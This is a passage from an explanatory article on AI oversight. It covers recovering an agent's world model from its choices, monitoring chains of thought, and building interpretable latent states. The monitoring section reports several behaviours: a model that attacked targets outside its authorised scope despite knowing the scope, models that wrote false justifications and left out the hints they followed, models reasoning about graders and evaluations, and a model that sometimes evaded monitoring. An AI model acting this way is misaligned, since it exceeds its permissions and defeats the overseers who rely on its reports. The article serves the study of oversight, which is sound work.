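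Good scores on such tests may not carry over to questions that nobody can check. A commenter on *oversight assistants turning compute into understanding*, a post about Transluce's agenda, asks how to train an assistant to recognise cheating that fools expert programmers, and how well these methods would withstand optimisation. If developers retrain a model each time a reader reports a problem, training may favour versions whose activations the reader misreads. The error rate measured on the earlier version would then no longer apply.

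## What can be learned about a model's beliefs from its behaviour?

Probes and learned readers need access to a model's activations. Overseers who lack that access, or who don't trust the readout, can still set the model tasks and watch what it does. Suppose a warehouse robot can fetch a part through a short aisle that pallets sometimes block, or through a long, clear one. If it takes the long aisle, it probably expects pallets in the short one. A single choice like this is weak evidence, since the robot may just plan badly. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good at a wide enough range of goals, its choices are enough to work out an approximate model of its environment.

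### Red button or green button

The theorem is about an agent's policy, the rule that selects its next action given its goal and everything that has happened so far. It assumes that there are finitely many states, that the agent always sees the current state, and that it can eventually get from any state to any other. In state s, action a leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. A world model here is a list of estimates of P, one for each combination of s, a and s′.

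To estimate one of these probabilities, an overseer gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. Suppose s is "the box is on the shelf", a is a push, and s′ is "the box is on the floor". The robot must do one of the following:

- press the green button, then push the box 50 times, putting it back in place before each push, with at most k falls
- press the red button, then push the box 50 times in the same way, with more than k falls

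The robot can't change how often a push makes the box fall, so its best option is to press the button for the likelier outcome. The overseer poses the problem for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and records the first k at which the robot presses green. Only the first action matters, so nobody has to wait for the pushes.

If the box falls with probability 0.3, the chance of at most 14 falls in 50 pushes is 45%, and the chance of at most 15 is 57%. A perfect agent therefore switches to green at k = 15, and the overseer estimates P as 15/50, or 0.3.

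The theorem allows for agents' mistakes with a failure rate δ. For every goal up to a certain length, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. With δ = 0.5, the robot may press the wrong button as long as that button's chance of success is at least half that of the right one. In the example, it can press either button at k = 14 and k = 15, so the switch comes at 14, 15 or 16, and the overseer's estimate lies between 0.28 and 0.32.

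### Why rare events drop out

The general bound on the error is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where P̂ is the overseer's estimate, P is the true probability and δ is the failure rate. The remaining symbol, n, is the greatest depth of goal for which that failure rate holds, and depth counts the sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. Each push takes two sub-goals, one for getting into position and pushing, and one for the outcome. Pressing the button adds one more, so 50 pushes give n = 101.

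| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error | Error as a share of P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.07 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.014 | 141% |

The bound is often loose. For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.5 it allows an error of 0.09, but the error in the example could not exceed 0.02. The last row, however, reflects a real limit. If the box falls 1% of the time, there is a 61% chance that it never falls in 50 pushes. A perfect agent therefore presses green even at k = 0, so the overseer estimates P as 0. The agent would behave identically for any P below about 1.4%.

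This is a serious gap for oversight because the events overseers most want to ask about are rare and catastrophic. With 50 trials, they can't tell whether a robot expects a manoeuvre to injure someone once in a hundred attempts or never. Distinguishing P from 0 takes about 0.69/P trials, so a one-in-a-thousand event needs about 700 and a one-in-a-million event about 700,000. The agent would also have to remain competent at goals of that length. Richens and colleagues note that agents with a limited horizon or an imperfect success rate need not learn low-probability transitions. If the overseer's estimate is 0, the agent may therefore have a correct belief that the test missed, or it may have no belief about the event.

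Overseers could split a rare disaster into more common steps. If the disaster requires six successive failures, each with a probability of 0.1, they could estimate each step separately. But the errors multiply, so if every estimate were 0.14, the predicted risk would be about 7.5 times too high.

### Twenty states and five actions

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained their agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

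| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Deeper queries helped at first and then stopped helping. The remaining error is probably in the agent's own model of the world. An agent with 500 steps of experience has tried each of the 100 combinations of state and action about five times, so its model is rough, and further queries can't improve it.

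Every agent failed completely at some goals, so δ = 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. The procedure still worked well on average. However, the agents were built to plan with an explicit learned model, so the experiment tests whether the queries can extract a model known to be there, not whether an agent trained without one acquires it anyway.

Even this small world has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities. Finding each switching point by repeated halving takes about six queries at 50 trials, or about 12,000 queries for all of them. A world described by 30 yes-or-no variables has more than a billion states, so overseers of a real robot could query only the few transitions they cared about most.

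### What the choices don't reveal

The theorem shows that a capable agent's policy contains information about the world. Since the activations determine the policy, this information must be somewhere in the network, but it need not be compact, shared between tasks, or readable by a linear probe. Richens and colleagues also do not claim that the agent plans with a world model. The CartPole controller that earned high rewards despite poor long-range predictions does not contradict the theorem, because it had mastered only one goal and the theorem applies to agents that have mastered many.

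The queries also don't work on agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. To choose between two pushes, such an agent only needs to know which is more likely to topple the box now. It would make the same choice whether the probabilities were 2% and 1% or 90% and 80%. Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the size of any transition probability.

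The original proof also required the agent to see the full state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed this requirement and extended the proof to agents that choose at random. For a random agent, the overseer must find out which button it presses more often. The failure rate must be below 0.5, because an agent that tossed a coin would get half the best success rate without knowing anything. For P = 0.5 and 50 trials, the bound for an agent with δ = 0 is about 0.11, up from 0.07.

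The extended theorem covers even an agent that can't see anything. The agent needs the right odds to choose the right button, but once it has pressed one it needs no further knowledge, because it can wander at random until it pushes the box. This argument assumes the agent has unlimited time, and Cifuentes notes that a penalty for delay might make the result false.

Inferring a model's beliefs from its behaviour also requires goals that concern the true state of the world. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. In the SmartVault example, an agent that is excellent at keeping a diamond in the camera picture need not have any belief about the real diamond. Overseers would have to test it on goals about the diamond itself, and they would need a reliable way to tell whether it had achieved them.

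### When the agent is wrong

The theorem recovers the true probabilities, but overseers often want to know what an agent believes because it may be mistaken. Suppose a door opens on 20% of attempts but a robot expects it to open on 80%. If the robot has to choose between two goals, at most 25 openings in 50 attempts or more than 25, it will choose the second and almost always fail, which makes it too incompetent for the theorem to apply.

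Richens and colleagues give a variant for this case. They assume that, according to the agent's own world model M, its choices achieve at least 1 − δ of the best possible success rate, whatever happens in reality. The same queries then recover M within the same bound, and the overseer gets the answer 0.8.

But this variant assumes that the agent has a world model, which the original theorem proves. It also assumes that the agent acts on M consistently and tries to achieve the goals it is given. A robot that presses the wrong button because it plans badly would appear to have a false belief. A probe might do better in that case, since it can find knowledge that the agent fails to act on.

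The queries have other advantages over probes. They work even when the developer keeps the weights private or the model's representation of the state is spread across many units. They also avoid the question of whether the knowledge lies in the network or in the probe. But the overseer still has to describe the states in terms the agent can act on, so an ontology mismatch would reappear in the wording of the goals.

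### Certifying one transition at a time

According to the bound, an overseer could recover an arbitrarily accurate model from an agent with any failure rate below 1, as long as that rate held for long enough goals, but in practice it won't. Suppose the best action at some step works 95% of the time and the agent's choice works 90% of the time. If a goal requires that step 20 times, the agent's chance of success is 34% of the best possible, and with 100 repetitions it is less than 1%. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for agents whose actions depend only on the goal and the current state. Unless such an agent is optimal, no failure rate below 1 holds for goals of every length.

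They propose certifying individual transitions instead. The overseer uses goals whose best success rate depends on only one probability, such as a choice between exactly r falls in n pushes and exactly r + 1. The agent's answers confine P to an interval. If the true value lies inside it, the overseer certifies the transition, and the estimate satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

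In the algorithm, n is the number of trials, and δ must be below 0.5. With n = 50 and P = 0.5, the bound is 0.01 for an agent with δ = 0 and 0.04 for one with δ = 0.1, instead of 0.07 for both.

Rare events remain a problem. With 50 trials, a perfect agent prefers "no falls" to "exactly one fall" whenever the probability of a fall is below about 2%, and the method then estimates it at about 1%. A one-in-a-million accident and a one-in-a-hundred accident would therefore both get a certificate with the same estimate.

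The overseer also has to know the true probability already, from a simulator, past records or direct measurement. An overseer can use the certificate to confirm that a robot's expected braking distances match the measured ones, but not to settle a question that nobody can check. Lu and colleagues found much smaller errors for certified transitions than for the rest, which is to be expected because the procedure uses the true value to decide which transitions to certify.

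Their maze experiment is more informative. In a maze of 625 cells, they put a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but on the writing task it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops. An overseer could use certification to audit a plan by checking only the few steps the plan depends on.

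Lu and colleagues make no claim about transitions that fail, because the agent may have held a wrong belief or planned badly. They also proved that when an agent performs poorly on a set of goals, one can construct a false world model in which the same behaviour looks competent. The robot that takes the long aisle might expect pallets in the short one or might just be bad at choosing routes, and its behaviour on those goals can't show which is true.

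### Reading what a model writes

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Overseers can also monitor this text for signs of trouble, usually with another language model. If the text accurately reflects what the model is doing, one sentence may reveal a belief that would take dozens of either-or queries to establish.

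*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) described monitoring a model's chain of thought as a promising but imperfect and possibly fragile way to detect an intent to misbehave. It urged developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. OpenAI has said that reading chains of thought helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour in its models, according to Gizmodo. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes research presented at ICML in which monitors that saw only a model's actions missed problems that its written reasoning revealed.

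Written reasoning can also help explain behaviour an overseer has already seen. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran simulated cybersecurity tasks with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra completed an attack on targets outside the authorised scope in 29.2% of runs, the Financial Express reported in *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. The actions alone could mean that it had misunderstood the scope, but its reasoning showed that it had often recognised the scope and gone ahead anyway. This points to a problem with its aims more than its beliefs. However, the behaviour became much less common when the researchers stated explicitly that anything not listed was out of scope, so the model may have understood the boundary less well than its reasoning suggested.

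Overseers also care whether a model thinks it is being tested, since it might behave differently if it does. In a November 2026 study of six models, OpenAI counted how often they wrote that they suspected an evaluation. According to Exame, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts on one test, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes examined from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These figures include only the suspicions that the models wrote down. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) stresses the same limitation in its measure of "metagaming", where a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it.

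### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers can test what a chain of thought leaves out by changing something that affects the answer. In April 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models test questions with hints about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Exame reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications and didn't mention the hints.

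The low percentages may overstate the problem. Zaman and Srivastava argued in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had been labelled unfaithful counted as faithful under other measures. Still, a monitor that searches for a particular influence can miss it if it isn't named in the explanation.

A chain of thought is readable by design, but the model may not use what it writes there. An overseer could use the either-or queries to check. The overseer would ask an agent to write down how likely a box is to fall, then find the point at which it switches buttons. If it writes 5% but switches at 15 falls in 50 pushes, its choices reflect an estimate closer to 30%.

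Showing a monitor a model's reasoning can make the monitor less accurate. In a simulated security test by the AI Security Institute, a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. Exame reports that it missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of records nor an explanation. A plausible justification in the reasoning might have led the monitor to miss the violation, or the two models might have had similar blind spots. Overseers should therefore measure a monitor's error rate with and without the reasoning before assuming that the reasoning helps.

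### Reasoning that has become harder to monitor

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that reasoning models were poor at altering their written reasoning on request. This was fairly reassuring, because a model that can't easily change what it writes is more likely to leave useful evidence.

By September this had changed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra described the model as less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports lower monitorability across most lengths of output. In tests with chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens of whether models could alter their reasoning when told to, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases.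 GPT-5.6 Sol complied in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%, according to the Financial Express. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when researchers instructed it to.

OpenAI points out that its findings come largely from such adversarial tests, and that Astra seems better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But this drop is hard to interpret because monitorability fell too. If the system that raised the flags relied partly on written reasoning, some of the drop could be due to missed problems. OpenAI cautions in its system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should take the limitations of monitoring into account.

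OpenAI has since studied why monitorability changes. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, measures two indirect signs of it. The first is how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, because a model that can plan internally may write nothing to monitor. This ability improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, and with some changes in architecture. The second is how well a model can control what it writes, which reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase. The study describes both signs as imperfect and, according to Inc. Russia, warns that an ability to change written reasoning does not prove an intent to deceive. OpenAI still expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

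On 2 December 2026, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported the same trend in the AI Security Institute's pre-deployment tests, where several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. OpenAI had already concluded in September that auditors need techniques that go beyond the chain of thought, and it is investigating monitors that read activations. Those monitors would face the difficulties with distributed codes that overseers could avoid by reading a model's written reasoning.

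## Can models be built to expose their state, and at what cost?

Trained models are hard to interpret partly because nobody designed their latent states to be read. Designers could choose a training method or architecture that makes particular variables easy to find.

*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out that several sets of latent variables can fit the same observations equally well, so data alone can't reveal the true ones. Identifiability, a guarantee that training recovers the true variables up to stated ambiguities, therefore requires assumptions about both the world and the training method.

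### A guarantee for one kind of world

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves such a guarantee for LeJEPA, a version of the joint-embedding predictive architecture. LeJEPA trains an encoder on pairs of related observations, such as two nearby frames of a video, and pulls the two latent vectors in each pair together. To prevent collapse, it also pushes the overall distribution of vectors towards a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread in every direction.

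The proof assumes that the world has N true variables z and that some unknown process turns them into an observation, such as an image. The variables must be independent of one another and have the same distribution in both observations of a pair. Each must change by a rule of its own plus random noise. For the main theorem, the variables are also Gaussian with variance 1, and they change as

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

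where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two observations. Let h(z) be the latent vector that the encoder produces when the world is in state z. The training error reaches its minimum only when

h(z) = Qz

where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

This is because distorted features are less similar across a pair. Any feature the encoder computes is the sum of a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, whose correlations across the pair are ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on. If ρ is 0.9, a purely linear feature has a correlation of 0.9, while a feature whose variance is 80% linear and 20% quadratic has a correlation of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882. Pulling pairs together amounts to maximising this correlation, so the best features are linear.

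### Two variables after a rotation

Suppose z₁ is the position of a robot arm along a shelf and z₂ is the brightness of the room, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. One possible Q gives

h₁ = 0.8z₁ − 0.6z₂

h₂ = 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂

| Arm position z₁ | Brightness z₂ | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 |

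Neither h₁ nor h₂ means anything by itself. h₁ is 0 in both the first and last rows, although the arm has moved and the room has become brighter. An alarm set on h₁ would sometimes miss the arm's movement and sometimes go off because the lighting had changed.

But 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ gives the arm's position exactly in every row, and −0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ gives the brightness. Each variable is linearly readable and is encoded along a single direction, even though no single unit represents it.

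An overseer needs a few labels to undo the rotation, because a Gaussian cloud with equal spread looks the same from every angle, however much unlabelled data there is. In the exact case, two labelled examples are enough to find the arm's direction here, or N examples in a world with N variables, provided that no example's latent vector is a weighted sum of the others.

Klindt and colleagues also proved that planning in the rotated coordinates leads to the same actions as planning with the true variables, as long as rotation doesn't change the planner's objective. Rotation preserves distance to a goal, but not a rule like "keep the arm to the left of the ladder", which depends on z₁ alone. Someone would have to find the direction that corresponds to z₁ in the rotated coordinates before giving the planner that rule.

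### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem held up well in artificial worlds that met its assumptions. Linear readouts recovered the true values of up to 2,048 variables with an R² above 0.999.

But the assumptions exclude many of the variables that an overseer would want to read. A door is either locked or unlocked, so that variable isn't Gaussian, and Klindt and colleagues proved that the linear guarantee holds only for Gaussian variables within the class of worlds they study. They leave variables that go round a circle, such as an object's heading, as an open question. Even a rolling ball breaks the independence assumption, because its next position depends on its velocity. A linear probe may still work on these variables, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

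Training also never reaches the exact minimum. A further theorem limits how far the latent state can be from a pure rotation in that case, but the limit is loose when the two observations are very similar. A linear feature's correlation is 0.09 higher than a quadratic one's at ρ = 0.9, but only about 0.01 higher at ρ = 0.99, so training that falls slightly short of the minimum can leave a large distortion.

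The researchers also trained encoders on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. For some encoders, the joint positions were drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution. For others, the images came from recordings of a trained controller moving the arm. The last column of the table shows how much of the latent state's variation the joint angles explain linearly.

| Training pairs | First joint (probe R²) | Second joint (probe R²) | Latent state explained by joints (R²) |
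|---|---|---|---|
| Random positions, ρ = 0.99 | 0.95 for both joints together | | 0.95 |
| Controller, 1 frame apart | 0.71 | −0.03 | −0.39 |
| Controller, 8 frames apart | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Controller, 64 frames apart | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.44 |

Klindt and colleagues stress that the total R² on the controller's recordings (the last column) never exceeds 0.5, though probes scored higher. With frames 8 apart, both joints are fairly readable, but a weighted sum of their angles explains only half of the variation in the latent state, so an overseer who read only the two angles would leave the rest unexplained.

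The controller moves the arm towards goals, so its recordings cover a narrow range of positions. The researchers recommend training on exploration that resembles a random walk. A real robot would have to spend time moving at random and might hit something.

Designers also have to decide how large the latent state should be. In a test world with eight variables, an encoder with fewer than eight dimensions recovered as many variables as it had dimensions and did poorly on the rest. Nobody yet knows what determines which variables the encoder keeps, so a latent state that is too small might leave out one that matters for safety.

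### A deck of cards seen in two colours

Even a perfect learner may be unable to find the true variables if its sensors don't reveal them. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) studies this problem from the perspective of a designer who builds a simulated world to test an AI agent before deployment. The agent sends actions and receives outcomes. The most it can learn about the world is the probabilities of the outcomes given its actions. The paper calls these probabilities the interface. If two world models have the same interface, no agent can tell them apart, however capable.

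Their example is a robot handling a deck of cards. It can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and its camera shows only whether the top card is red or black. The obvious world model stores the order of the cards. With 13 cards, there are 13! possible orders, or about 6.2 billion.

Since the robot sees only colours, the designer can merge all orders with the same colour pattern. If seven cards are red and six are black, 1,716 patterns remain. Merging states that behave identically is called bisimulation.

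Alternatively, the designer can model what the robot knows. Rosas and colleagues suggest counting the red and black cards seen since the last shuffle, which takes roughly 13² = 169 states. If the robot has seen four red cards and one black one, three of the remaining eight are red, so the next card is red with probability 3/8. But the counts are enough only for the first pass through the deck, because the cards then repeat in the same order. An exact model would also have to track the order of the colours, which takes at most 16,383 states.

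These smaller models are easy to understand, but neither represents the ace of spades. The omission doesn't affect a simulation of the robot, but it is an extreme ontology mismatch for an overseer who wants to know where that card is, because no readout of either model could locate it.

Rosas and colleagues also proved that among the models an agent could keep up to date from its own history, there is a unique smallest one. Agents that predict perfectly with the same sensors and actions therefore have equivalent states, apart from redundancies. This gives some formal support to the hope that different learners arrive at the same concepts, but only if they share sensors and actions and predict perfectly, which trained networks don't do.

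### Smaller states with negative weights

Designers can shrink some models further by using quasi-probabilities. These are weights that add up to 1, as probabilities do, but may be negative.

Suppose a robot faces two boxes, each either full or empty. A screen tells it which of the four possible arrangements it is facing. The robot may open one box, and then a machine refills or empties both at random. An ordinary model needs at least four states, because each arrangement leads to a different pair of certain predictions. With quasi-probabilities, three states are enough, because the fourth can be written as

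both full = (only left full) + (only right full) − (both empty)

The predictions are still correct. The left box is full with probability 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the right box with probability 0 + 1 − 0 = 1.

But the weights can no longer be the chances of being in each situation, because one of them is −100%. A designer can't use them to draw a situation at random, so the model can't replay an episode as a sequence of situations. An overseer who added up the weights of the states with both boxes full would get 0, because none of the three remaining states has both full, but the true probability is 1. The robot never encounters this problem because it can't open both boxes.

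Rosas and colleagues show that a designer who allows negative weights can always reduce a finite model to the smallest possible number of states. They describe the resulting models as opaque, so the most compact state may not be the easiest to interpret.

However, "opaque" may be too strong a word if the overseer has a linear probe. In the example, the weight on "only left full" is 1 whenever the left box is full and 0 whenever it is empty, so the probe could directly read whether the left box is full. In general, the probability of any outcome the agent could observe after a given series of actions is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. The smaller model loses the list of possible situations, along with facts the agent can't test, such as whether both boxes are full.

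These are results about models that a designer could construct. They don't show that trained networks use negative weights.

### Running a model backwards

An overseer investigating an accident wants to know which earlier states led to it. Suppose 10% of boxes start near the edge of a shelf, and a push knocks down 60% of those but only 5% of the others. If a box has fallen, the probability that it started near the edge is

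0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 57%

Rosas and colleagues call an estimate like this a retrodictive belief, and they show how to update it as the record of actions and outcomes grows. An overseer can use it to decide where to look for a cause, then check the suspected cause by running the model forwards again with the box further from the edge.

Some models can also run backwards in full, starting from a bad state and generating the states and outcomes that preceded it. This would let an overseer search for tipping points, the moments after which the bad state became likely. It works only if the later state and the action just before it determine the probabilities of the earlier state, regardless of any other actions.

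Shuffling can break this condition. If the deck starts in a known order, its order before a shuffle depends on how many cards the robot had already moved, and the shuffled deck doesn't show how many that was. This problem doesn't arise if the robot can only move the top card to the bottom or the bottom card to the top, since each action undoes the other. Many real actions are more like shuffling. If a robot empties two bins into one, the combined pile doesn't show which items came from which bin.

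### Giving latent dimensions a physical meaning

Designers who know which variables they want can build them into the model. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, call a model physically interpretable if there is a translation v from latent states to physical states such that

v(dyn(z)) = dyn_phys(v(z)) for every z

Here dyn is the model's own prediction step and dyn_phys is the true physics. The definition resembles Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's first condition for a faithful world model, but the translation runs from latent states to physical ones rather than the reverse. It doesn't limit how complicated v can be, so a model could satisfy it and still be unreadable with a linear probe. In practice, Peper and colleagues train specific latent dimensions to each match a physical quantity, which makes the translation trivial.

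Their four principles are as follows.

- Divide the latent state into parts with different jobs. A driving model might have one part for the car's own motion, one for its motion relative to other vehicles, and one for other visual details.
- Make each part respond correctly when the image changes. Brightening a scene should leave the physical part alone, while shifting an object in the image should shift its position variable by a matching amount.
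- Use every available form of supervision, from exact labels to ranges of possible values and general knowledge about motion.
- Generate the image in pieces, with a small decoder for each object, so that engineers can verify the decoders one at a time.

Designers can penalise jerky motion by adding (p₁ − 2p₂ + p₃)² to the training error for every three successive positions p₁, p₂ and p₃. The penalty is 0 for positions 0, 1 and 2, and 4 for positions 0, 1 and 4. It also applies to an object that really is speeding up, so giving it too much weight would distort the positions.

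The researchers tested each principle in two simple simulated environments, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, which have four and eight physical variables. In these tests, the first three principles made the predicted physical variables more accurate. Separating the physical part of the encoder reduced errors, especially over longer periods. Estimating unlabelled velocities from successive positions also reduced errors. Training the model to respond correctly to shifts helped more with the lander than with the cart. The researchers did not measure whether the models controlled the cart or the lander better.

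Generating images in pieces had a measurable drawback. The table compares one large decoder with three small ones. Structural similarity measures how alike two images are, and identical images score 1.

| Environment | Decoder | Parameters | Mean squared error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Single | 200,259 | 0.029 | 0.997 |
| Cart Pole | Three parts | 144,665 | 0.052 | 0.996 |
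| Lunar Lander | Single | 360,773 | 0.188 | 0.869 |
| Lunar Lander | Three parts | 78,101 | 0.306 | 0.629 |

Peper and colleagues describe the quality as comparable, which is reasonable for the cart's structural similarity but not for the lander's. Errors rose by 81% for the cart and 63% for the lander, but the decoders were 28% and 78% smaller. Smaller decoders should be easier to verify, though the experiments included no verification.

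The comparison also changes both the decoder's size and its input. The three small decoders received only the exact physical state, while the large one received the model's learned latent state. The lander's eight variables describe the craft but not the shape of the ground, which varies between episodes. A decoder that receives only those variables lacks the information to draw the ground correctly, which may account for much of the lost quality.

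### What the unlabelled dimensions can carry

Designers usually leave some dimensions unlabelled for this reason. The baseline models in these experiments had 64 latent dimensions, and only the first few were labelled. *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning* (2024) describes a similar split between a physical part and one for the remaining visual information needed to rebuild the image. The two training aims compete, because one rewards encoding a few physical quantities and the other rewards keeping all the detail.

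Training a variable to be readable doesn't ensure that the model uses it properly, as PokeWorld's extra targets for drag showed. A warehouse robot might have a labelled dimension for the distance to the nearest person but rely instead on a second, less accurate estimate in the unlabelled visual part of its state.

Overseers could check for this in three ways:

1. Train a probe on the unlabelled dimensions alone. If it can read the distance, the model has a second copy.
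2. Change the labelled distance and leave everything else as it was. If the forecast doesn't change as it should, the model isn't relying on the label.
3. Take two episodes with the same labelled values and exchange their unlabelled dimensions. If this changes whether the model predicts a collision, those dimensions contain something relevant to safety that the labels miss.

The third test can reveal a missing variable before anyone has named it. But exchanging 60 dimensions at once may create a combination the model has never encountered, so a changed forecast justifies further investigation but doesn't prove that a variable is missing.

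Designers could remove the unlabelled dimensions altogether, but the model's state would then omit anything they had failed to list, such as the ground beneath the lander. Keeping a smaller unlabelled part is a compromise, though even one unlabelled dimension can hold a second estimate of a distance.

### Predicting ahead on a grid

Training can also make a variable easier to read without assigning it to a particular dimension. In August 2026, a researcher tested this kind of training in a small, informal experiment. Small transformers moved around a grid. They never received their absolute position and had to infer it from nearby walls and their own moves.

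One model learned only to predict the next token. The others also learned to predict further ahead, either several future tokens or their own next latent state. A linear probe for the exact position scored about 0.71 on the next-token model and about 0.95 on the others. When the researcher made the models four times larger, the position became even harder to read from the next-token model. This fits the finding in PokeWorld that predicting sixteen steps ahead made an object's position and velocity more readable.

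A strong nonlinear probe couldn't recover the position from the ordinary model either. This suggests that the ordinary model often didn't contain the exact position, so the extra training may have both improved the model's estimate and made it easier for an overseer to read. That is still useful, but it isn't evidence that the method would expose information a model already holds in an unreadable form.

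The experiment also suggests that a more compact latent state isn't necessarily easier to monitor. The model that predicted its own next latent state had the most compressed state, but its monitor didn't need fewer dimensions and wasn't more robust. The monitor that needed the fewest dimensions came from the training method that produced the most spread-out state. This is possible because a state that spans many dimensions can still encode position in only two of them, while a compressed state can spread position across all of its dimensions.

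The published results don't cover whether the extra training made the models worse at their main task or how much computing time it took. The researcher warns that the results have no bearing on deception or hidden goals, because training a model to predict ahead doesn't reward it for exposing either. The next planned test is on simulated agents that use software tools. Probes would have to detect whether the user has authorised an action, and whether an instruction came from the user or from a document the agent retrieved.

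### Variables made of statements

A much more ambitious proposal would give every latent variable a meaning in words. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) outlines a Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. Its world model would generate causal theories whose variables are statements in ordinary or formal language, such as "the diamond is on the pedestal". A separate inference machine would use these theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question.

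The design separates a statement from the fact that somebody made it. Suppose a guard writes that the diamond is on the pedestal. The system observes what the guard wrote, but it treats the diamond's actual location as a hidden cause. If there is a 10% chance that a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake, and the fake would fool the guard 80% of the time, the probability that the real diamond is there is

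0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 92%

If the guard always recognises the real diamond, the guard's report raises the probability that the diamond is real only from 90% to 92%, because the guard would probably have written the same thing about a fake. A system that imitated the guard would answer "yes". The proposal uses this difference to try to avoid the human simulator, a reporter that gives the answer a person would believe.

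Bengio and colleagues expect the theories to be fairly easy to understand, because the system would favour short theories that allow inference with little computation. They compare this to the way people use chemistry for molecules too large to model with quantum physics. However, such theories tend to work only in a limited domain. The system might use one set of variables for molecules and another for cells, so an overseer could understand each theory without finding one state that all of them share.

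A variable's label also doesn't determine what the variable tracks. As in the SmartVault example, the data may fit two explanations equally well, one about the real diamond and one about anything that looks like it. An ideal Bayesian system would keep both and assign each a probability, but a trained approximation might keep only one and label it "the diamond is on the pedestal" whichever one it kept.

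The proposal is a research plan, so there are no measurements of its accuracy or cost. In theory, the inference machine approaches the correct probability as it gets more computing power. With limited computing power, it could get the details of a theory slightly wrong or miss a good theory altogether. Bengio and colleagues think error estimates could help with errors in the details. To reduce the risk of missing a theory, they would give the system all existing scientific theories as candidates, but this doesn't help if nobody has thought of the right one.

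The inference machine would be an ordinary neural network, because calculating most answers exactly would take far too long. Bengio and colleagues concede that its more precise answers "will generally remain uninterpretable", like an expert's intuition. The network could therefore rely on patterns that appear in none of the written theories. On small problems, where exact calculation is possible, overseers could test for this by changing a statement in a theory and checking whether the network's answer changes by the right amount. On larger problems, they could ask for an explanation in terms of causes, but they would still need evidence that the answer depended on that explanation.
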